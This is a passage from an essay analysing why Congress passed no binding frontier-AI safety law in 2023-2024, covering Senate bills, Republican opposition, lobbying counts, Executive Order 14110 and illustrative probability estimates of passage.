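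But each of those four narrow laws also let members protect children, trafficking victims or humiliated teenagers, or oppose foreign adversaries. In 2023, a reporting rule for frontier models had no victims to protect, and it would have bound the American companies that members hoped would beat China. No leader in either chamber had made it a priority. A fair starting estimate of the chance that a reporting rule would become law by January 2025 is roughly 10 to 20 percent, before considering what happened to the actual AI bills.

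The shock rows do not apply because ChatGPT, though it surprised and alarmed many people, had not bankrupted a company or destroyed a city.

### Whether AI was different from social media

One objection is that Congress's record from 2021 to 2024 is a poor guide to AI because the failures all concern social media and data, where the parties' positions had hardened and the companies had spent more than a decade building lobbying operations. In 2023 neither party had taken a side on AI, OpenAI had hardly any presence in Washington, and its chief executive was asking to be licensed.

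Congress passed the 1998 law on children's websites when commercial websites were only a few years old, and Markey's long effort to update it suggests that Congress finds it harder to regulate an industry once it has grown. But Congress does not always regulate young industries. Two years before the 1998 law, it gave online companies the protection of Section 230. Senator Adam Schiff of California told a 2025 hearing that the companies had asked for it on the ground that a "nascent industry" needed room to innovate. Congress also left gene splicing alone, though it was new and nonpartisan.

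The argument about partisanship is weaker than it looks, because partisanship did not stop the closest comparable bills. The privacy bill lost only two of 55 votes in committee, and the child safety bill lost only three of 94 on the Senate floor. Bipartisan goodwill would have helped an AI bill through the same early stages, but it would then have faced the same congressional leaders who blocked those bills.

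Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were developing frontier models or investing in companies that were, already had large Washington offices. Montgomery's testimony for IBM shows that established firms were ready to argue for narrower rules from the start.

AI also had to compete with the older causes for the same members' time. Kerry describes Congress turning its attention from privacy to AI and protecting children online after ChatGPT, and by April 2024 all three issues were awaiting action. In Roll Call's *Congress’ tech plate is full, with little time at the table*, Linda Moore, head of the industry group TechNet, expected at most narrower AI measures before the election, such as limits on election deepfakes or funding for research computing.

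AI legislation had one advantage over privacy legislation. The ADPPA had failed over preemption because California already had a strong privacy law and a regulator to defend it. In 2023 no state had a law on the safety of frontier models, so a federal reporting rule would not have threatened any existing state law, and sponsors could have left preemption out of the bill. The advantage was temporary. In May 2024 Colorado enacted a broad law on high-risk AI systems, and that summer California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. By 2025 Congress was arguing over whether to suspend state AI laws, and any federal bill had to take a position on preemption, which Pelosi had objected to in the ADPPA.

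## How far the AI bills of 2023 and 2024 got

No bill that would have bound AI developers came to a floor vote in either chamber of the 118th Congress. The one that made the most formal progress, sponsored by Senators Thune and Klobuchar, cleared a Senate committee on 31 July 2024. Congress also failed to pass a bill that imposed no obligations on developers and that the largest AI companies wanted. Both bills originated in the Senate, where Chuck Schumer had made AI a personal project.

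### Schumer's eleven months

In June 2023 Schumer announced his SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of aims for AI policy without any bill text. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate stalls on artificial intelligence legislation while Schumer organizes ‘forums’*, he said that "months would be the proper timeline" for legislation, but indicated that nothing was likely to move before 2024. He wanted senators to learn about the technology first, so he organized nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, instead of relying on ordinary hearings. According to Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate*, one aim was to let senators ask basic questions without looking ignorant.

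The series opened on 13 September with Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the guests, and ended with two sessions on 6 December. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, put the total at 165 guests.

The eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", came closest to the concerns of the AI safety movement. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reports that Schumer began by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state their probabilities of doom and of a hopeful outcome. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit worried about human extinction from AI, put the probability of doom in double digits. Several guests said zero, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell noticed that those guests were almost exactly the ones with money at stake. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators at this session, both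 Democrats, although any binding bill would need Republican votes.

Participants disagreed about whether the forums had helped, though most of the participants and consultants Axios interviewed thought they had built momentum for legislation. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, said Congress had moved "surprisingly quickly" by its own standards. Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little argument there was over the role of government. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the senators were well informed and that about 80 staff members were taking notes.

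Others thought the forums had used up time Congress could not spare. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, was disappointed that they had led to little more than conversation, and told Axios that disagreements among the big companies had been "paralyzing" for Congress. By the end of 2023 lawmakers had not moved any of the proposed AI rules, according to The Hill's *AI threats loom over cautious Congress*. Even Klein thought it essential to have text moving within the next couple of months, before the election took priority. Schumer published his group's roadmap in mid-May 2024, nearly eleven months after the framework. He told the Senate it would help with "getting the committees here in the Congress to start figuring out" bipartisan bills (Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Release of the Roadmap*).

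The forums caused delay, but they probably did not prevent a law from passing. Committees could still work during them. Thune and Klobuchar introduced their bill in November 2023, before the forums had ended, and the committee then took more than eight months to vote on it. A bill that passed the Senate in October 2023 would have reached a House without a Speaker.

A better criticism of the forums is that senators easily agreed that government had a role, but nobody asked them to agree on a duty or a penalty. After the second forum, in October, Schumer said that the government needed to spend at least $32 billion and that even the Republicans in the room accepted this, The Hill reported. The roadmap then called for $32 billion a year for AI work outside defense and left regulation to the committees. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, had warned in January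 about this kind of "light touch" result, with money for research and nothing on the concerns that had put AI on the agenda.

### What House Republicans refused

In June 2024 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, met Republican committee chairs and the Republican members of the House's AI task force. Axios' *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (2024) reported, citing someone in the room, that House Republicans would not support bills that created agencies, required licenses, spent money on research, "unleashed" trial lawyers on developers or placed "burdens on new developers". That ruled out licensing, liability and the $32 billion in research spending, and on a strict reading it ruled out mandatory reporting as well.

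Scalise was nearly as blunt in public, telling Fox News that "there's no consensus right now" and describing new regulation as a solution to "a problem that doesn't exist". He allowed that Congress could look at gaps in existing law. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, still hoped to pass a short list of "easy, basic bills" that year. Ted Lieu, his Democratic counterpart, said he was surprised at how little Scalise knew about the task force's work.

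By the summer of 2024, both the House leadership and Young, the Senate Republican who had done most to help Schumer, opposed licensing. Young told Axios that he and Scalise agreed on "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime", and that every AI bill with a chance in the Senate that year fitted this view.

These statements are strong evidence about 2024 but weaker evidence about the summer of 2023, when most members had not yet taken a position and no House leader had published a comparable list. An early bill might have met less resistance, or it might have made Republicans take the same position a year sooner.

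### From licensing to voluntary testing

The table shows how far the main proposals got.

| Proposal | Rung on the ladder | Lead sponsors | Furthest stage by January 2025 | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | Licensing and liability | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | An outline, never a bill | House Republicans; IBM, on licensing |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Liability | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Failed request for unanimous consent, December 2023 | Ted Cruz; industry and civil liberties groups |
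| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Mandatory reporting, with light enforcement | John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Approved by Senate committee, July 2024 | Nobody on the record in committee |
| Election-deepfake bills | Binding on political advertisers, not developers | Klobuchar (D), with Republican co-sponsors | Approved by Senate committee, May 2024; failed request for unanimous consent, July 2024 | Deb Fischer |
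| Future of AI Innovation Act | Testing institute | Maria Cantwell (D), Todd Young (R) | Approved by Senate committee, July 2024; left out of year-end bills | Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans |

Hawley and Blumenthal published their framework on 8 September 2023. Besides licensing and liability, it covered national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Blumenthal called it the first tough blueprint for enforceable AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation*. The following June he still expected to introduce a bill within a couple of months and was discussing it with IBM, which opposed licensing. The Congress ended without the bill being introduced. In September 2025, the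 two senators introduced a bill that would keep advanced models off the market until they met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

The best-known licensing proposal of 2023 therefore never existed in a form that Congress could pass. One other strict bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, came too late to pass. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced it in December 2024, about two weeks before every pending bill expired. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to undergo a federal review for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) includes the bill in its survey of proposals from that Congress.

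Hawley and Blumenthal did have the text of a much shorter bill. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Josh Hawley's Senate office, announced it on 14 June 2023, four weeks after Altman's testimony. The bill would have made clear that Section 230's protection from lawsuits does not extend to claims based on generative AI. It would have created no regulator or new safety standard, but people harmed by a chatbot's output could have sued its maker without first arguing about immunity.

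On 13 December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent (Congressional Record, 2023). He argued that the companies he had questioned in the Judiciary Committee had nothing to fear from it, since every one had denied that Section 230 covered its AI. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, partly because no committee had debated the bill or heard testimony on it. He also pointed to the $38 billion invested in American AI startups that year, which he said was more than 14 times the Chinese figure, and did not want to expose the whole industry to trial lawyers. Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once preferred lawsuits to regulation for disciplining technology companies. Cruz replied that he still liked liability, but only "in a focused, targeted way".

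Groups outside the Senate shared Cruz's opposition to the bill. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) describes a joint letter against it from groups that seldom agree, including the technology lobby Chamber of Progress, the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the American Civil Liberties Union. They feared the bill would harm free expression as well as innovation. Someone else would probably have objected if Cruz had not.

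A single objection sometimes only delayed a bill. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming blocked the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-generated sexual images, in June 2024 (Axios' *Catch me up* (2024)), and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent six weeks later. Klobuchar's election bills did not pass, although the Senate Rules Committee had approved three of them in May. On 31 July she asked for unanimous consent on two, which would have banned deceptive AI content about candidates and required disclaimers on political advertisements. Deb Fischer of Nebraska objected, and Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch* judged the issue to be at a standstill until after the election. The House had not acted on the bills.

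On the same day, the Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills, according to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). It had postponed the meeting several times, and Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, as Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported the day before. Only one of the ten, the Thune–Klobuchar bill, contained enforceable duties. Those duties depended mainly on what a system was used for, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, so a company could have trained the most capable model in the world without falling under them.

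*Executive Session* (2024) shows that the committee passed this bill by voice vote, so no senator had to take a public position on it. The CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to computing power and data, got a recorded vote, and seven of 26 senators voted against it. Since seven senators opposed even help for researchers, the voice vote on a regulatory bill should not be read as unanimous support. Still, Thune was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, and his sponsorship is the best evidence that a light binding measure could attract support from the party's leadership.

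### The institute bill and the end of 2024

The Future of AI Innovation Act had the best prospects of any bill in the table. It would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law and required it to write voluntary standards. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it in the week of the committee vote, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted licensing, also welcomed it (*Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation*, 2024).

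Cruz tried to replace the bill's whole text with a ten-year moratorium on regulations drawn from Biden's executive order or his earlier "AI Bill of Rights". No other senator supported this. Some of Cruz's smaller amendments succeeded, including one to stop federal agencies from saying that AI should be designed "in an equitable way". He still opposed the bill, which MeriTalk quoted him as saying would write "a radical AI Safety Institute" into law.

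With the election approaching, none of the ten bills had much chance of its own floor vote. Mintz thought Schumer probably meant to attach AI measures to a must-pass bill at the end of the year. The Senate's defense bill already had a package of 93 amendments, some of them on AI. Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) described the package as having the backing of both parties and of the committees responsible for each subject. A House committee had approved its own bill on the institute, sponsored by Obernolte and Lieu. In October more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked the leaders of both chambers to pass a bill on the institute before the Congress ended. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several AI safety groups.

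In a speech on 10 December, Schumer said that he and Speaker Johnson had agreed that the committees should keep working together to finish AI legislation by the end of the year (Congressional Record, 2024). "We were feeling quite good about that," he said, until the November elections. Senate Republicans then left the talks, he said, and abandoned more than a year of work. He thanked Young and Rounds and blamed a "handful" of their colleagues. He said he was still talking to Johnson and hoped for some progress in 2025.

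This is one party leader's account, given five weeks after his party lost the presidency and the Senate, and he did not say which bills the agreement covered. Johnson had said that spring that he opposed overregulating AI companies. The two men could easily have agreed to pass "AI legislation" with very different laws in mind. But Axios's reporting supports the central claim. Lawmakers had hoped to put several AI measures, including the one on the institute, into must-pass bills, but a few Republican holdouts prevented it. One of them was Cruz, who regarded the measures as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

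Young said that nobody had raised a substantive objection to the institute bill, and offered to rename it. He had a point about the content, because the institute could not compel anyone to do anything. Cruz objected mostly to who had created it and what else they wanted from AI policy. After the 5 November election, Cruz also had good reason to wait, because his party was about to control the White House and both chambers of Congress, and he was about to take over the Commerce Committee. A compromise in December would have given Democrats something he could block by doing nothing.

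The bill would probably have passed if Cruz had given way, but it would still have needed Johnson's agreement and a larger bill to carry it. One option was the defense act. In the same weeks Johnson refused to add a bill on antisemitism to that act, saying that it would be "strictly limited to matters pertaining to national security" (Jewish Insider, *How the Antisemitism Awareness Act fell apart*, 2024). An institute that tested models for biological and cyber dangers might have met that standard. The other option was the year-end funding bill, which was also meant to carry the Take It Down Act. It became unusable when Trump demanded a smaller bill without most of the extra measures (The Washington Times, 2024).

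### What the lobbying figures prove

Critics of the industry offer a simpler explanation, that AI companies paid to stop regulation. Lobbying did grow. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, found 460 organizations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The total for 2024 was 648 (*AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*, 2025). Articles written during 2024 give lower numbers because they cover only part of the year. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 2,136 individual lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*).

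The counts measure how many groups lobbied on AI but not which policies they wanted. *AI Lobby Expands* explains that OpenSecrets searched lobbying disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", so a university asking for research money or an AI safety group seeking a strict law would count the same as a company fighting a licensing rule. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* reports that the groups on its list for the first nine months of 2023 included nonprofits and universities as well as companies and trade associations.

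The newer firms spent little on lobbying by Washington standards. OpenAI began lobbying in 2023 and spent $260,000 that year, then $1.7 million in 2024. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz increased its spending from $950,000 to $1.7 million over the same period. These figures come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), which also reports that ByteDance spent $10.2 million in 2024, the year it lost the fight over TikTok.

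Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the industry's campaign had worked, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. But lobbyists have an interest in saying so, and the bill that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed also failed. Congress would have passed it if the companies had controlled the outcome. Lobbying may well have mattered earlier and less visibly, for instance while Blumenthal was trying to reconcile a licensing bill with IBM's views, but published counts of lobbyists can't show whether it did.

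### A study of 150 AI bills

Most of the bills in the table got a committee vote, which is unusual. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, sorted 150 federal AI bills from Congress.gov, dating from 2017 to August 2025, by where they ended up. It classed 89 of them, or 59.3 percent, as stalled in committee. Another 26 had no action after introduction, 14 expired, and 13 reached a chamber's calendar but didn't get a vote. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and Congress rejected one.

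The study's general picture is believable, but its numbers have problems. These categories add up to 146 bills, not 150. The headline figure is that only 4.23 percent of AI bills reached a final outcome, compared with 6.25 percent of all bills. But the study defines a final outcome as being passed or declined, and only four of the 150 bills, or 2.7 percent, meet that definition. The sample is also far from complete, since members of Congress introduced 181 AI-related bills in 2023 alone. It includes bills from 2025 that were still pending when the count ended, and it misses provisions that passed inside larger bills.

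The study's most surprising finding is that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, which would mean that advocates wasted their time looking for co-sponsors. But the statistical support is thin. The model tested twelve characteristics at once, for which the standard Bonferroni correction requires a *p*-value below about 0.004. The result for sponsors was 0.027, so the finding is not statistically significant unless the published figure already includes the correction. Khan and colleagues suggest that broader coalitions bring more debate and so slow a bill down, but the study's categories may also have produced the pattern. A bill that nobody noticed could count as "no action", while a bill with many sponsors and some committee interest counted as "stalled".

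*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a later study by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, points the other way. It analyzed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement across parties was the decisive factor in whether a bill became law. It also found that states were enacting AI laws at eight times the federal rate. State bills vary widely and many are minor, but the gap suggests that AI was a harder subject for Congress than for legislatures in general.

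### How close the strongest and weakest bills came

The licensing proposal did not come close to passing. Two senators were committed to it, but there was no bill, and no House Republican leader was willing to consider it. The liability proposal reached the Senate floor for one afternoon, where it met an objection that had broad support outside the chamber.

The Thune–Klobuchar bill is harder to judge. By Volden and Wiseman's figures, about one in five Senate bills that got past committee in the last comparable Congress, from 2019 to 2021, became law under their own names. This bill had a powerful Republican sponsor and no declared opponents in committee. But it had only five months left to pass, most of them taken up by an election, and House Republicans had just said they would reject new burdens on developers. Its chance when it left committee was perhaps one in twenty. A reporting rule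 for frontier models would have faced the same obstacles without a bill already through committee, which lowers the earlier estimate of 10 to 20 percent to around 5 percent.

The institute bill came much closer. By November 2024, a Senate committee had approved it, a House committee had approved a counterpart, the main AI companies supported it, and the Senate majority leader was looking for a larger bill to attach it to. It might have made it into the Senate's year-end package if Cruz and a few colleagues had changed their minds, and Johnson was still in talks. But Leicht and others treated this bill as the safe option, and even it depended on the goodwill of Cruz, who associated it with Biden. A bill that also imposed duties and penalties would have needed his consent too, and some of the companies that lobbied for the institute would probably have lobbied against it.

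## Whether different choices by safety advocates would have changed the result

Advocates could not replace Cruz, Johnson or Schumer, but they could choose what to ask for, whom to approach first and how many people to send. Different choices would have mattered only if they had won over someone who could stop a bill, and in time. Text for the defense act had to be ready by the summer of 2023 or 2024. A separate bill probably had to pass the Senate by mid-2024 for the House to have any time to take it up before the election.

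### Finished text and Republican sponsors

If advocates had been handing out a short, finished bill on frontier AI when Altman testified in May 2023, Durbin might have scheduled a markup that autumn. He chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and had spoken in favor of an AI agency, and staffers were asking Orpheus for such a bill. But nobody had one. According to Green-Lowe, four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023, and the group published its first model bill in April 2024. Romney and three colleagues released a two-page framework that same month and took until December to turn it into legislation. With a ready draft, they might have had a bill in time for the committee votes in summer 2024.

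Better-drafted legislation would probably have persuaded only a committee chair. Schumer wanted to hold his forums first, and the Speaker had no reason to care how well a Senate bill was drafted. Hawley and Blumenthal had finished text for their Section 230 bill in June 2023, but one senator's objection stopped it six months later.

Recruiting Republicans first would have helped more, because a bill needed nine of them for cloture. Thune was the best prospect, and advocates could have asked him to add a reporting rule for frontier developers to his own bill before the committee voted on it in July 2024. Some House Republicans were also willing to listen. The Center for AI Policy endorsed Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, who later wrote to AI chief executives with pointed questions about their voluntary security commitments.

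However, several AI bills already had prominent Republican sponsors and still failed. Besides the bills from Thune and Young, Axios mentions the VET Act, a bill on auditing AI systems co-led by Republican Shelley Moore Capito. It cleared the Commerce Committee and then stalled. Republican sponsors could get a bill through committee, but they did not win over Cruz or the House leadership, who would have needed something in return.

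### A narrow rule in the defense act

Congress has previously used the annual defense authorization act to impose a reporting duty on private companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to tell the Treasury Department who really owns them, became law as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2021. Akin Gump notes that Congress had to override Trump's veto of the whole defense act, which he had issued for reasons unrelated to the reporting duty.

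Adding AI legislation to another bill may also suit a proposal that needs votes from both parties. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) found that lawmaking looks less partisan when bills passed as part of other laws are counted.

To get a short rule on reporting safety tests into the final text, advocates would have had to persuade the armed services leaders who negotiate it, and then Speaker Johnson, by early December 2024. The history of the ownership rule suggests that this could take years. Representative Carolyn Maloney had introduced a version of that rule in every Congress since 2009, according to *NDAA to require beneficial ownership reporting for private corporations and LLCs* (Sherry, 2020). Johnson also had a personal reason for caution because, as Jewish Insider points out, he was about to have a very small majority and needed his party to stay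 almost united to re-elect him as Speaker.

Even a coalition of technology companies backed by the White House's AI chief failed in December 2025 to get preemption of state AI laws into the defense bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. A reporting rule would have been a smaller request with fewer opponents, and it might have fared better. Green-Lowe's group did try to add provisions to defense and spending bills, but late. By spring 2025 it had submitted fifteen proposals for the next round of these bills, after several offices invited it to.

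### Trading safety rules for preemption

Preemption of state AI laws was the one thing advocates could have offered that Cruz, Scalise and the companies might all have wanted. State legislators introduced over 440 percent more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022, according to Brookings, so companies could expect to face different rules in different states. In March 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute asked Congress to override state and local AI laws, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Offering one national safety rule in place of fifty state rules might have interested House Republicans who would otherwise have refused any new requirement.

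The offer to preempt state AI laws would have been worth little before the summer of 2024, when SB 1047 was moving through California's legislature, and that left about six months to reach an agreement. It might have persuaded the Speaker, but it would have lost some Democratic votes and risked defeat in the Senate, where any bill needed Democratic support. Republicans were divided on preemption too. Semafor reported in December 2025 that their divisions had kept a moratorium on state AI laws out of that year's defense bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a similar trade, a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That proposal soon ran into trouble over how much state law it should displace.

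### A larger campaign with outside allies

Green-Lowe says that most congressional offices will support a bill only if they think it has a good chance of passing. One of their most common questions to his group was what some other organization thought of its policy. Unions, churches, insurers or parents' groups could have reassured these offices, but the safety movement had about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, so it had few people to recruit such groups.

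Support was thin even for a small, relatively uncontroversial bill. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024 would have spent $5 million on developing ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe's group was the only organization listed as endorsing it, although other advocates could have signed a letter of support without a mass movement behind them.

A broad coalition begun in mid-2023 could have won over some undecided senators by the following summer. It seems less likely to have persuaded Johnson, who resisted the far larger campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act. Green-Lowe's own group, with about six staff on average, held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. It persuaded three offices to strengthen their bills, but none of those bills passed. He reasonably blames an unusually unproductive Congress, but more meetings would not have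 made Congress more productive.

### Executive Order 14110

Advocates did get a mandatory reporting rule in 2023, but from the president. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general-purpose model that could also do serious harm. Companies had to disclose:

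- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do harm, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model copying itself.

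The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would pass the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days. The order did not require permission to train or release a model, so a company could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway.

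The reporting rule drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad power over private industry for national defense. The rule was a small part of a very long order, which covered civil rights and the government's own use of AI as well as safety. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat at the March 2024 hearing, said the order gave more than 50 agencies over 100 tasks.

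This route was appealing because it had only one veto player, who was willing. Many advocates believed that Congress would do nothing significant soon and that time was short. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compared waiting for a "non-functional Congress" to watching a boat sink (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*). Some supporters also hoped the rule would leave the government with an office experienced in handling this information, whose powers Congress could later expand.

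Republicans quickly opposed Biden's executive order on AI. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office (Lovelace 2024). In January, Chatterjee and Bordelon reported that Cruz's staff were considering changes to the Defense Production Act to weaken the order, and that Thune was working with Cruz. They also wrote that Republican staff on the Commerce Committee were reportedly slowing all AI regulation there. Rounds, who had helped Schumer run the forums, said AI was not a national emergency.

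At the March hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called this use of the act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general. In July the party promised in its platform to repeal the order, saying it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, according to Fortune (2024). Thierer told the Washington Examiner that the pledge was an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's decision to act alone. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting rule lasted less than 15 months.

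The timing only partly supports the view that Biden's order turned Republicans against AI safety rules. More than five months passed between Altman's testimony in May 2023 and the order in October, and no binding bill got a committee vote in that time. Thune introduced his own bill in November, within weeks of the order, and two months later was working to curb the order. He evidently saw no contradiction between sponsoring a modest statute and opposing compulsory testing imposed by executive order. Many of the order's critics would have disliked the same rule in a statute. Thierer testified against a new regulatory structure for AI, whoever created it, and the House Republicans who met in June 2024 objected to burdens on developers in general.

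Connolly also pointed out that Republicans' own witnesses at an earlier hearing had praised the order, one calling it an important step. Mace may have made the rule sound broader than it was. She said it applied to developers "even considering" new AI systems, without mentioning that it covered only very large models.

The order probably did the most damage to the AI Safety Institute bill, which Cruz opposed as an extension of Biden's approach. If Biden had never signed the order, the bill might well have passed, but it would not have bound anyone. Advocates probably could not have stopped the order, either. Brookings notes that the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and later obtained voluntary commitments from companies. Advocates could have asked Biden to leave frontier models to Congress, but Republicans would still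 have had a sweeping Democratic order on AI to campaign against.

### The exchange under Green-Lowe's post

Advocates argued about this in the comments on a May 2025 post by Green-Lowe that called for more spending on advocacy. One reader wrote that advocates had offered technocratic policies to whoever was in power, which happened to be Biden's administration. This reader thought that carrying out some of those policies had been enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral. Another reader doubted that the opposition would last, since Republicans had dropped their resistance to Biden's policies in other areas and some were supporting protection for AI whistleblowers that week.

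Green-Lowe mostly agreed with the second reader. He thought Republicans disliked regulation in general and wanted to be seen rejecting Biden, but the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for Trump's administration to take a position. He still thought it "careless" to have pushed for an order that only one party supported. He argued that the order would have reduced the danger only slightly, and that going around Congress made it harder to pass the stronger measures that had to follow.

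A reader replied that many advocates had not expected Congress to act, and asked whether Green-Lowe was proposing to prepare legislation and wait for a crisis. Green-Lowe said he was, and admitted that he had not been very optimistic about immediate passage. The reader conceded that Green-Lowe might be right about the order, but had supported it at the time because it drew attention to safety testing and made regulation of training seem more normal. The reader added that having to report bad results gives a company a strong reason to avoid them.

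Green-Lowe's admission weakens the claim that a law was within reach. He ran one of the few groups that openly lobbied Congress for binding rules on frontier AI, and he had good reason to present the prospects for a law favorably. His group was also late to follow his advice about courting both parties. By his account, it revised its model bill in April 2025 to make it "more Republican-friendly", giving more work to private auditors and less to a government agency. That was a year after the first version and three months after the 118th Congress ended.

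Later events support the view that Republican opposition would soften. In December 2025 Semafor quoted Hawley and Rounds saying that Congress should act on AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but the review is voluntary. Republicans had come to accept government testing of frontier models, but not yet a law requiring developers to submit to it.

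### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can show the difference that better advocacy might have made. The probabilities below are guesses, chosen to make the arithmetic clear. Each assumes that the bill has already got past the earlier steps, so multiplying them gives the chance that a separate bill with binding duties becomes law.

| Scenario | Committees | Senate floor time | Cloture | House passage | Signature | Chance of a law |
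|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7% |
| Better-prepared bill | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.3% |
| More willing House leaders | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| More support at every stage in Congress | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 13.2% |

Excellent preparation that helps only in committee raises the chance by 1.6 percentage points, because the bill still has to clear every other step. In the last row, the chance is nearly five times the starting guess, although no single step's probability rises by more than 0.2. This is the best argument for recruiting Republican sponsors and outside allies, who could have helped a bill at several steps.

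Attaching a rule to a must-pass bill skips the three middle steps. Suppose a reporting rule had a 0.5 chance of getting into one chamber's defense bill and a 0.1 chance that negotiators and party leaders would then keep it, and that the final act was certain to become law. The rule would have had a 5 percent chance of passing, in line with the earlier estimate for such a rule. Raising the 0.5 to 0.8 now adds three points instead of 1.6, since fewer obstacles remain. To reach 20 percent, advocates would also have had to raise the 0.1 to 0.25. Much of the disagreement about 2023 is over whether advocates could have done anything to make Johnson and the negotiators that much more likely to keep the rule.

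All these inputs are open to dispute. A 0.5 chance in committee looks high for the licensing framework, which never became a bill, and perhaps low for Thune's bill, which cleared its Senate committee. Volden and Wiseman's figures for the Congress of 2019 to 2021 make 0.3 a plausible guess for House passage of a bill the majority leader disliked. But a bill that had just won 60 Senate votes, including at least nine from Republicans, might have changed his mind. People who multiply many steps together often forget that success at one step can improve the chances at the next, so they set the later numbers too low. The opposite mistake is to assume that a sponsor who helps in committee will help equally with the Speaker.

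### Mistakes and their cost

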